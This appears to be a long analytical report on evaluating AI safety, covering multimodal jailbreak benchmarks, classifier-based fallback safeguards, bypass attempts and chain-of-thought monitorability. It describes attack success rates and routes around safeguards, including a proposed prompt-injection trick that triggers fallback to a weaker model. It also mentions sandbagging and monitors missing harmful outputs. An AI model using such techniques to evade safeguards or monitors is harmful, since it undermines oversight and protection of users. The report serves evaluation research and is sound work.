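For the first four models, reasoning training roughly doubled or tripled the harm score on text but changed it much less on images. The image attacks already got past most of the base models' refusals, so there were few left for reasoning training to weaken. Mulberry-Llama is an exception only on text. On images it did clearly worse than its base model, which undermines Fang and colleagues' suggestion that it could be a blueprint for safer reasoning models.

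The increase in harm score also depends on the topic. On plain-text requests about illegal activity, the base model, Qwen2.5-VL, had an average harm score of 0.04, and the reasoning model, R1-Onevision, had 3.03. On financial advice, the scores were 4.04 and 4.35. The average increase across topics therefore depends heavily on how many of them the base model refused to help with.

A month later, *Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 reasoning models, seven of which had a base model to compare against. It used three jailbreak tests and two tests of whether a model notices danger. In the danger tests, nobody tries to trick the model, but it has to combine the picture and the text to see that a request is risky.

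Across 21 comparisons on the jailbreak tests, attack success rates rose by an average of 11.53 percentage points, with increases in 20 of them. LLaVA-CoT had the largest increase, about 30 points over the three tests, while MM-Eureka hardly changed. Fang's study tested an MM-Eureka model with a different base. Its safety also changed little on images but fell a lot on text, so a test that used only images would have missed most of the decline.

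The study had no base models to compare its two commercial models with. FigStep attacks succeeded 32.2% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and 89.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, so the ability to reason evidently doesn't determine how safe a model is.

Lou and colleagues report that long reasoning can improve safety on the two tests of whether a model notices danger, but their evidence is thin. Kimi-VL-Thinking gained 10.93 points on one of them, SIUO, and in the example they show, it picks up a risk that its base model ignored. But R1-Onevision lost 12.63 points on the same test and LLaVA-CoT lost 10.18, and the seven pairs lost an average of 2.5 points. On the other test, MSSBench, no pair moved by more than 2 points. These results suggest that reasoning helped one model considerably and that SIUO can detect such a gain.

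Lou and colleagues also replaced each picture with a caption written by a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. On MM-SafetyBench, this lowered the attack success rate for six of the eight models tested, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which went from 66.49% to 48.21%. Llama 3.2 Vision's rate rose from 38.45% to 58.52% on that test and from 5.71% to 44.29% on another, JailBreakV. Captions may also change what the request conveys, since the captioning model can spell out a detail that was hard to see or leave out an important one.

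The two studies disagree about how often harmful answers follow harmful reasoning, which matters for monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought. Fang and colleagues found that 93.7% of harmful answers came after harmful reasoning, in a pooled sample from three models. A monitor that read only the reasoning would miss the other 6%. Lou and colleagues judged 72.2% of R1-Onevision's answers on FigStep unsafe, and the same monitor would miss 41% of those because they followed reasoning judged safe. R1-Onevision was in both studies, so the choice of attacks and grading rules probably accounts for much of the difference.

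Both are early studies of mostly small research models built to score higher in subjects like mathematics. They show that adding reasoning without attending to safety can make a model less safe, but they are weaker evidence about models from companies that do safety training afterwards.

### The same request with and without a picture

Images can weaken refusals even in models that don't reason. *MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 972 samples from MM-SafetyBench, each available as text alone and as text with an image.

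| Model | Refused as text (%) | Refused with an image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 41.56 | 0.62 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35 | 4.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.00 | 49.79 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.23 | 49.28 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02 | 57.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.03 | 46.91 |

On average, the refusal rate of the four open models fell by 31.61 percentage points from 57.5% on text requests, a drop of more than half. The refusal rates of the two commercial models, both much newer, fell by 26 and 22 points.

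A model may fail to refuse a harmful request because it didn't understand the picture, in which case it probably can't give much help either. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash compare the two versions of each request, and these rated 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs, respectively, as having the same intent. They also had GPT-5.4-mini classify the answers that were not refusals, and between 83% and 98% of these, depending on the model tested, dealt with the harmful request at least in part.

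The second check is less convincing for LLaVA-NeXT, because 69% of its answers were only partly on topic. The percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers out of the 933 requests the model didn't refuse, so the researchers seem to have classified a sample. The objection fails for Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision, where 70% and 80% of the answers fully addressed the request.

The paper also looks at what happens inside the models. Write $e(x)$ for a model's internal representation of request $x$ at a chosen layer, and $\mu$ for the average representation of harmless requests of the same input type. The researchers used text requests to find the direction $d$ that leads from harmless requests to harmful ones that the model refuses. The position of a request along that direction is

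$$s(x) = (e(x) - \mu)\cdot d$$

and the model tends to refuse when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. To estimate $\tau$, they pushed harmless requests along $d$ until the model began refusing them, separately for text and for images.

In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of harmful text requests were past the threshold, but only 42.6% of harmful image requests were. When the researchers pushed harmless image requests along $d$ by the threshold amount, the four models refused between 68% and 92% of them. When they pushed equally far in the opposite direction or an unrelated one, the models refused at most 18%. The refusal mechanism therefore still works when there is an image, but many harmful images don't trigger it. Training the models to move harmful image requests past the threshold raised their average refusal rate to 99% and reduced their usefulness by less than 2%.

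### Why text and image results cannot be added

So far, reasoning training and images have each usually made models less safe. Adding the two effects is a sound way to estimate the safety of a reasoning model that reads images only if reasoning has the same effect on safety with text as with images.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSight*, a safety-testing toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory, found that it doesn't. They compared the safety rates of reasoning models and other models on text and image tests, where a higher rate is better. On text, reasoning models were slightly ahead in two categories (0.78 against 0.76, and 0.63 against 0.61) and behind by more in two others (0.63 against 0.69, and 0.68 against 0.76). The text row below averages these four of the study's six categories, and the image row gives the study's overall average.

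| | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.705 | 0.680 | −0.025 |
| Text and images | 0.5383 | 0.5633 | +0.025 |

Let $s_{00}$ be the score without reasoning or images, $s_{10}$ the score with reasoning only, $s_{01}$ the score with images only and $s_{11}$ the score with both. If the effects simply added up, the combined score would be

$$\hat s_{11} = s_{10} + s_{01} - s_{00} = 0.680 + 0.5383 - 0.705 = 0.5133$$

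The observed score was 0.5633, which is 0.05 higher. Statisticians call this difference an interaction. A tester who knew only the other three scores would have predicted that reasoning makes image-reading models less safe, which is the opposite of the observed effect. Measuring those three scores more carefully would not help, because the interaction can be found only by also testing an image-reading model with reasoning.

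Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model compare the picture with the text and so catch attacks that split harmful content between them. This is plausible, but they didn't test it in isolation, and these averages can't establish the cause. The text and image tests used different benchmarks and largely different models. Only six models took both tests, and Kimi-K2-Thinking, which doesn't accept images, took only the text test. Individual scores on the image tests differed by as much as 0.33. With about six models in each image group, replacing one that scores 0.40 with one that scores 0.55 would shift the group's average by 0.025, which is the whole advantage of reasoning.

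The two earlier studies provide better evidence of an interaction, because each compares a model with its own base. In Fang's results for R1-Onevision, adding the effect of reasoning training to the effect of images predicts a harm score of 5.7, but the scale stops at 5 and the actual score was 4.24. The interaction here is at least partly a ceiling effect. Mulberry-Llama was well below the maximum. The same calculation predicts 2.28 for it, and it scored 3.44.

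Lou's captions allow a similar comparison. On MM-SafetyBench, attacks with pictures succeeded 33.8 percentage points more often against LLaVA-CoT than against its base, but with captions the gap was only 1.5 points. For R1-Onevision, the gap was 13.1 points with pictures and 16.8 with captions. Using pictures instead of captions therefore widened the gap greatly for LLaVA-CoT but narrowed it slightly for R1-Onevision.

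These results also seem to conflict with DeepSight's finding that reasoning models did better on images. The most likely explanation is that the studies compare different things. Fang and Lou measured how particular models changed after reasoning training that mostly ignored safety. DeepSight compared groups of models from different companies, many of them commercial products with their own safety training.

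### Training safety into the reasoning

If reasoning training weakens refusals because it ignores them, developers could include safety in the same training. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL in *SaFeR-VLM*. They started with about 159,000 examples and selected 10,000 on which seven existing models gave middling and inconsistent responses. The model being trained answered each request five times, and a second model checked whether each response was safe. If one wasn't, the first model had to explain what was wrong with it and try again. The second model then scored both the reasoning and the answer, and training favoured the attempts with higher scores.

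The 3-billion-parameter model's average safety score across six benchmarks rose from 35.81 to 70.15. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 49.26 to 81.91, ahead of GPT-5-mini at 75.44. Helpfulness also rose, from 48.25 to 78.97 for the smaller model and from 73.29 to 84.45 for the larger one. A response counted as safe only if GPT-4o-mini gave it the highest possible safety mark.

Yi and colleagues took some of their training examples from two of the collections that also supplied test questions, so improvement on those two is less surprising. But the larger model also improved on two collections that supplied no training data, from 35.63 to 62.73 on SIUO and from 10.46 to 56.94 on MSSBench. In one SIUO example, a user asks for a slogan for an extreme eating challenge. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one, while the newly trained model pointed out the health risk and suggested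 something safer.

It is less clear how much of the gain depends on judging the reasoning. Rewarding only the answer raised the small model's score to 58.56, about two-thirds of the total improvement. Rewarding only the reasoning raised it to 57.66, and rewarding both raised it to 63.83. The step in which the model corrects itself added the rest. Ordinary safety training aimed at answers would therefore probably achieve a good part of the gain. The study also measured helpfulness on the same safety benchmarks, which is a weaker check for excessive refusals than a separate set of harmless requests.

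Still, these results are strong evidence against the idea that reasoning must make image-reading models less safe. The safety losses in the early studies reflect how those models were trained. A tester therefore can't predict whether adding reasoning made a model more or less safe just from knowing that it can reason, or even which base model it came from.

### Image tests for GPT-6 Astra

Image tests take up very little of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI gave the models disallowed requests that combine text and images, using a set first introduced for ChatGPT Agent, and measured how often the responses were safe. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed about as well as their predecessors, except on erotic content, where they improved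 significantly.

OpenAI does not give the effort level for these tests or compare results across levels, though it does so in other parts of the same card. Several tests of whether Astra respects restrictions ran at maximum effort, and the monitorability tests cover a range of levels. The card therefore shows how Astra's conduct or chain of thought changes with effort, but not whether Astra handles harmful pictures differently at lower effort.

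Both GPT-5 models scored close to perfect on OpenAI's earlier image tests. If the current set is similarly easy, a good score on it is weak evidence that a model will respond safely to images designed as attacks.

The card also reports a test of dangerous knowledge that includes images. The test has 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, some with a picture, and a response must select every true statement and no false ones. Astra scored 55.78%, or 63.11% if refusals count as correct. The average for 36 human experts was 22.1%. OpenAI combines questions with and without pictures in one score, so the result doesn't show whether Astra does better or worse on those with pictures. Separate scores would help someone predict how the model handles laboratory photographs, though they matter little for deciding whether it is dangerous.

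A fuller safety test would send the same requests with and without images, at low and at high effort, and report all four results. MMALIGNER's paired requests would be suitable. The main difficulty is that interactions need a lot of data. With $n$ requests in each of the four cells and failure rates $p_1$ to $p_4$, the standard error of the estimated interaction, treating the cells as independent, is

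$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) + p_3(1-p_3) + p_4(1-p_4)}{n}}$$

For $n = 972$ and failure rates near 50%, this standard error is 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±6 points. An interaction of 5 points, the size in DeepSight, could easily go unnoticed. Using the same requests in every cell usually narrows the margin, as do lower failure rates, but a few hundred prompts would rarely be enough to detect an interaction of that size.

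### When the model also produces images and actions

All of these models take in pictures but produce only text. *Rho-1* (2026) presents a single 19-billion-parameter network that understands and generates text, images and video, reasons about them, and controls robots. The AI company Reka released it as a research preview on 5 October. Many systems do this with a central model that passes jobs to specialised ones, but Rho-1 handles everything as tokens in a single context. One part of the network predicts the next piece of text, while another turns random noise into an image or video clip over eight passes.

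In Reka's demonstration, a user has Rho-1 draw a lighthouse, put a box around it, animate the picture as a drone flight, and change the weather to a snowstorm. The user then asks what changed between the two videos. Before each response, the model writes a short chain of thought, and before making an image or video it also writes a description of the shot. Its reasoning about the last question wrongly describes the first video as sunny "with falling snow", but its answer leaves the snow out. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have been misinformed about the video, even though the user got a correct answer.

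Testing such a model for refusals takes more than adding image prompts, because the model may take in text, images or video and produce text, images, video or robot actions. That makes 12 combinations of input and output, or 24 if each can happen with or without reasoning. A grader that only reads text can't judge a generated video, and a harmless written answer may come with a harmful picture. Robot actions are even harder to test because whether a movement is dangerous depends on what is in front of the robot, so the tester has to specify the surroundings as well as the request.

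Replacing separate models with one also leaves developers fewer places to add checks. When a system sends requests to a separate image generator, the developer can inspect each one. Rho-1 has no such step. The developer could inspect its written shot description instead, but this would work only if the image reliably follows the description, which a tester would need to measure.

*SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 image-reading models on 2,000 harmful requests with pictures, both as single prompts and inside conversations of two, four, six and eight turns. Harmful responses generally became more common as the conversations got longer. Google's Gemma 3 models had the largest increase between a single prompt and a two-turn conversation.

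Zhu and colleagues wrote the conversations in advance with the help of other models and edited out refusals, so some of the increase may come from showing the tested model a history in which the assistant had always cooperated. A real attacker would have to get that cooperation first. The models in the study produce only text, whereas in a system like Rho-1 the earlier turns would include pictures and videos the model had made. A tester would need to find out whether those make it more likely to continue.

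## Claude Fable 5 and safeguards that pass requests to another model

GPT-5's router chose between models mainly for speed and quality. A developer can also use routing as a safeguard, by sending risky requests either to a model that handles them better or to one that can do less damage. OpenAI tried the first approach with ChatGPT in autumn 2025, and Anthropic tried the second with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In both cases, someone testing a model by name could get answers from a different one.

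### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced on 2 September that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, regardless of which model the user had selected. The main example was a conversation with signs of acute distress. OpenAI chose reasoning models because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

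By late September the company was testing this. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system decided whether to switch models for each message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. A tester who didn't ask could easily have attributed another model's answer to GPT-4o.

After the 3 October update to GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT instead sent these conversations to Instant if the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

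OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published on 27 October 2025, compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant. The share of acceptable responses rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on difficult conversations involving delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on conversations about emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The addendum reports these large gains for one model and has no results for the router, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT detected a sensitive conversation and switched models.

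As with GPT-5's ordinary routing, the failure rate in use depends on that share as well as on the model that receives the messages. The November 2025 comparison described earlier suggests that sending all the hard mental-health cases to GPT-5 Thinking in September would have prevented only about 29% of the August Instant model's failures. Most of the improvement came from retraining Instant, and after that the routing mattered mainly for people who had selected an older model such as GPT-4o.

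OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that the update had also reduced undesired responses in live traffic, by 65% for mental health and about 80% for emotional reliance. These reductions are smaller than the 90% and 95% implied by the prepared tests. The test cases were deliberately hard, so there is no reason to expect the same reduction in ordinary conversations.

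Detection is hard because the conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose, for illustration, a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other messages. Out of a million messages, it would flag 90 of the 100 real cases and about 1,000 others, so only about 8% of the switches would be warranted. In ChatGPT, an unnecessary switch does little harm beyond annoying the user, but it does more harm when a safeguard deliberately switches to a weaker model.

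### What happens to a flagged request

Fable 5 differs from the restricted Mythos 5 only in its safeguards. Anthropic judged that the underlying model's skill at hacking and biology could help attackers in ways that a search engine couldn't. It therefore added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop Fable from responding. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Requests for help building frontier AI models had a different safeguard at launch, but Anthropic soon replaced it with a classifier.

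The next step depends on how the request arrived. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Through the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a refusal category, but developers can turn on automatic fallback to another model. Some interfaces always fall back and record the switch as an event in the session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, worked this way, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Testers who used it had to search the logs to find which model had done the work.

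Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers broad enough to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful request would get through only if it looked very clearly safe. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost every biology query, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate researchers. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

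The case for fallback is that without it, users would get a refusal or no access to the new model at all. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. Users who never ask about biology or security get nearly the full model. Questions on those topics still get an answer from Opus 4.8, previously Anthropic's best generally available model.

### What independent testers found

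Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm that tested Fable 5 before its release, recorded fallback to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the index, which combines ten tests. This was the highest score of any model, and it includes the answers from Opus 4.8.

The fallback rate varied with the subject. It was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, but Artificial Analysis found a rate of only 2% on GDPval-AA, which consists of realistic office work. These rates also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 5%, because Anthropic counted sessions rather than tasks. The length of a task matters too. If each step has an independent chance $p$ of triggering a classifier, a task of $n$ steps involves at least one fallback with probability

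$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 0.5%, that is 0.5% for a single question and 22% for a 50-step job. A tester who estimated the rate from short questions would badly underestimate it for long jobs.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable scored 53% with fallback, with Opus answering 9% of the questions. Fable's score alone would have been 44% if Opus got all of those questions right and Fable would have got them all wrong, or 62% in the opposite case. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wider than Fable's lead of about 7 points over Opus 4.8.

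Vals AI, which also tests models independently, published two sets of results for Fable, one that included the answers from Opus 4.8 and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it moved Fable from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports both kinds of score for the successor that Anthropic released in September, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks.

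The table's last column gives the success rate on tasks that the named model completed without help. For Fable 5.1, this rate is calculated from Vals AI's task counts. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Test | With fallback | Refusals count as failures | Unassisted tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | GPQA Diamond | 93.18 | 55.56 | 89 to 100 |
| Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02 | 79.03 | 86.5 |
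| Fable 5.1 | SRE Bench | 22.90 | 10.69 | 41.8 |

On GPQA, Opus supplied correct answers to 37.62% of the questions (93.18 minus 55.56), so Fable must have refused at least that many. Fable answered at least 55.56% itself, so it refused at most 44.44%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% (55.56/62.38) and 100%. Most of the shortfall in its 55.56% score came from questions that the classifiers stopped it from answering, so the score alone is a poor measure of its scientific ability.

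SRE Bench is the most extreme case. Fallback models helped with 195 of its 262 tasks, and 32 of those succeeded. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the other 67 unaided. All three percentages in the table are correct, but the 41.8% covers only the quarter of the tasks that the classifiers let through. A customer with this kind of work would want the 22.90%, which is the success rate across all 262 tasks, or the 10.69% if their software doesn't use fallback.

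Anthropic's data retention terms prevented some testers from scoring Fable 5. Anthropic requires users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, which it says helps it detect attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's systems would have stored its private questions.

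### Why untouched and diverted tasks can't be compared

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of more than 1,000 long professional tasks, built with over 250 industry experts. Its evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, and Opus 4.8 took over at some point in some of the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable handled alone, 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over, and 22.0% overall.

It is tempting to read the gap of 5.2 points as the difference between the two models. But the classifiers decided which tasks went into which group, and they decided by subject. The diverted tasks contained more science and security, or at least more that looked like it, and those tasks may be easier or harder than the rest for any model. Let $F_U$ be Fable's pass rate on the untouched tasks, $X_D$ the observed rate on the diverted ones, and $F_D$ the rate that Fable would have achieved on the diverted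 tasks without the classifiers. Then

$$F_U - X_D = (F_U - F_D) + (F_D - X_D)$$

The first bracket is the difference between the two groups of tasks, and the second is the loss caused by the diversion. The evaluators observed only their total. Nobody outside Anthropic and its partners could measure $F_D$, because measuring it requires access to the model without its classifiers.

GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that were not diverted from Fable and 24.0% of all tasks, which implies a rate of 24% to 25% on the diverted ones. The diverted tasks were apparently no harder for GPT-5.5 than the others. If the same was true for Fable, diversion lowered its score by slightly more than 5.2 points. This is only a rough guide, since GPT-5.5 ran in different software and could have different strengths.

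Results from the diverted group also don't measure Opus 4.8 alone, because Fable had often started the work. LatchBio, a company that makes biology benchmarks, found that on most of its benchmarks, the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median such case, it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. The fallback model then continues a partly finished task, which could help if the start was good or hurt if it has to work out what another model was doing. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of tasks when it worked alone, but that figure seems to come from the untouched tasks, so comparing it with 17.6% is also inconclusive.

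Even the size of the diverted group is uncertain. The evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks, but the three pass rates imply a smaller share $d$:

$$22.8\,(1-d) + 17.6\,d = 22.0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \approx 0.15$$

If the true share were 35%, the overall rate would have been 21.0%. The two figures probably count different things.

A fair comparison would require running both models from start to finish on the same tasks, which Anthropic could do with Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Outside testers could at least run Opus 4.8 alone on the diverted tasks to see whether Fable's unfinished work helped or hurt.

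### Capability, use and attack

A tester can report three quantities for a system like this. For a given task, let $M$ be the success rate of the underlying model without classifiers, $O$ the success rate of the fallback model, and $d$ the chance that the classifiers divert an ordinary request. Let $b$ be the chance that an attacker gets past them. Ignoring any loss when one model takes over from another, the quantities are

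$$\text{capability} = M, \qquad \text{use} = (1-d)M + dO, \qquad \text{attack} = bM + (1-b)O$$

In a hypothetical hacking task, the underlying model succeeds 60% of the time and the fallback model 20%. If the classifiers divert 98% of ordinary requests to the fallback, users succeed 20.8% of the time. An attacker who gets past the classifiers on 5% of attempts succeeds 22% of the time, and one who gets past them almost every time succeeds almost 60% of the time.

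Capability should inform whether to release a model and which safeguards it would need. Anthropic measured much of this capability on versions without the usual refusals. Capability should also guide how well developers protect the weights, since a thief could run them without classifiers. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unprotected biology skills.

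Tests of the public model can miss this capability completely. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because its safeguards usually pass those requests to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack). A tester with access only to Fable could conclude that the new model was no more dangerous than Opus 4.8.

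Customers choosing a product, and anyone estimating the benefits and harms of everyday use, need an evaluation of what users actually receive, which has to cover the fallback model's safety as well as its ability. In the Gray Swan prompt injection test described earlier, attacks succeeded twice as often against Opus 4.8 as against Mythos 5. Anthropic applies the Mythos result to Fable, which is reasonable for steps that Fable handles itself. But an attacker who controls a web page could fill it with text about hacking to try to trigger a switch to Opus 4.8, which is more vulnerable to prompt injection. Testing Fable with its classifiers on would show whether this works.

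The attack quantity should guide decisions about whether the safeguards are strong enough and what to do when somebody gets around them. Anthropic's launch chart shows Fable making no progress on several hacking tests, but in those tests the safeguards blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus, and nobody tried to evade the classifiers. The results show that the classifiers recognise ordinary hacking tasks, which is necessary, but they give little evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against a determined attacker.

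Outside red-teamers in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses the safeguards entirely, and found none. If such discoveries come at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 hours is $e^{-1000\lambda}$. That chance is 5% when $\lambda$ is 0.003, so at 95% confidence the result is still compatible with a rate as high as one discovery every 333 hours or so. Ten people working full time would put in 333 hours in under two weeks. The UK AI Security Institute had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic claims only that breaking the safeguards should be slow and costly enough for it to notice.

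A successful bypass may still give an attacker very little. Compared with simply using the fallback model, the gain is

$$b\,(M - O)$$

which is small whenever the weaker model can do the same thing. Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it was the right comparison to make, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat it.

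Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. These scores are more informative than an attack success rate alone, which counts a harmless bypass the same as a dangerous one.

### The safeguards that users could not see

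At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard against helping people build frontier AI models, and users were not told when it was applied. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the original text of the system card. Anthropic would make Fable less effective on these requests rather than pass them to another model, using methods such as modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal activations to change its behaviour), or fine-tuning a small number of weights.

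Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable could speed up other developers building equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical barrier would also stop people who ignored the terms. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the original wording, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

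One argument for secrecy is that a visible notice shows people when they have triggered a classifier, so they can rephrase the request until the notice goes away. To resist that probing, a developer may have to make a visible classifier broader, which affects more innocent users.

Lambert objected that a model that becomes less capable without telling the user can't be trusted, and that the measure looked more like a way to protect Anthropic's market position than a safety measure. He asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier and a visible downgrade, as it did for biology. Anthropic switched to that approach on 11 June, two days after the launch. Flagged requests about frontier AI development now go to an Opus model, as other flagged requests do.

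For testing, the reversal was clearly an improvement. A tester can count fallbacks and report scores with and without them, as Vals AI did. With a hidden change to the prompt or the weights, a poor answer on an AI engineering task could mean that the model was bad at the task, Anthropic had weakened it, or both, and a tester couldn't tell which from the response. Comparing Fable with Mythos 5 might have helped, but independent testers had no access to Mythos 5. A rate as low as 0.03% of traffic offers little reassurance, because an AI engineering benchmark consists of exactly the requests that the safeguard targeted.

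### When the classifier changes

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users on 12 June, after the US government imposed export controls on them. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls, with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

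Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* measured the effect on the company's own benchmarks. On APEX-SWE, a test of software engineering, Fable's score fell by more than 10 points, to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from the records of running software, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on tasks that involve connecting systems fell by only 2 points. On APEX-Agents, which covers law, banking and consulting, the score went from 43.6% to 43.3%, a change well within the margin of error.

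A June score for "Fable 5" therefore overstates what programmers got from it in July, but is still a good guide for lawyers. As with a retrained router, testers can record the date and the fallback rate alongside the score, and repeat the test when the rate changes. They should also record the unit used for the fallback rate. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of output tokens, which can't be compared with the 8% of tasks it had reported for Fable 5.

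Later versions kept this arrangement but changed which requests it covers. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except for some searches for software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the current model still sends many flagged cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models. Teams doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for adjusted safeguards, so two customers who send the same request to Fable 5.2 may get answers from different models.

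## GPT-6 Astra and reasoning that is written down less

Testers of GPT-5 and Fable 5 often struggled to find out which model had answered. Even when testers know this, they may need to find out why the model acted as it did, and the chain of thought is usually the best evidence. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, writes a shorter chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra behaved better than Sol in most tests of conduct, but OpenAI judged one of the most realistic tests by reading the chain of thought.

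### Why testers read chains of thought

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that monitorability matters in practice because a monitor that detects worrying behaviour can trigger automatic safeguards or a human review in time to prevent harm. The monitor is often another language model, because AI agents produce more activity than people can read.

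A model's actions alone often reveal misconduct. If a model deletes a database, any monitor can see the command. The chain of thought matters most when misconduct looks the same as an honest mistake. OpenAI gives the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test or a piece of safety research. The written reasoning may show that the model intended to fail.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

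OpenAI uses a set of tests from Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The model under test performs a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what it did. The tests come in three kinds:

- In an intervention test, the tester changes one thing about the task, for instance by adding a hint. The monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
- A process test uses a task with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
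- An outcome-property test concerns something that the tester can measure reliably in the result, such as whether a program cheats to pass its checks. The monitor has to predict it.

OpenAI runs the monitor with three views of the same work. One has only the chain of thought, another has only the actions and outputs, and the full-context view has both. All three include the original task.

The score is called g-mean². It multiplies the true positive rate (the share of real cases that the monitor flags) by the true negative rate (the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone):

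$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

Suppose a hint changed the model's answer in 100 runs and made no difference in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the first group and 10 of the second has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a true negative rate of 0.9, so its score is their product, 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. One that flags runs at random with probability $p$ scores $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. Ordinary accuracy would be a worse measure, because if only 5 runs in 100 involved misconduct, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time.

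Some results are based on few cases. OpenAI leaves out an outcome-property result only if it has fewer than three positive cases, and with three, a single miss lowers the true positive rate by 33 percentage points. Averages over many tests are therefore more reliable than any single test's result.

### Shorter chains and empty ones

OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor for both models. With no attempt to make the models evade monitoring, longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, as Guan and colleagues had also found. Astra scored lower than Sol at most chain lengths when the monitor had access to only the chain of thought, and the gap narrowed as the chains got longer.

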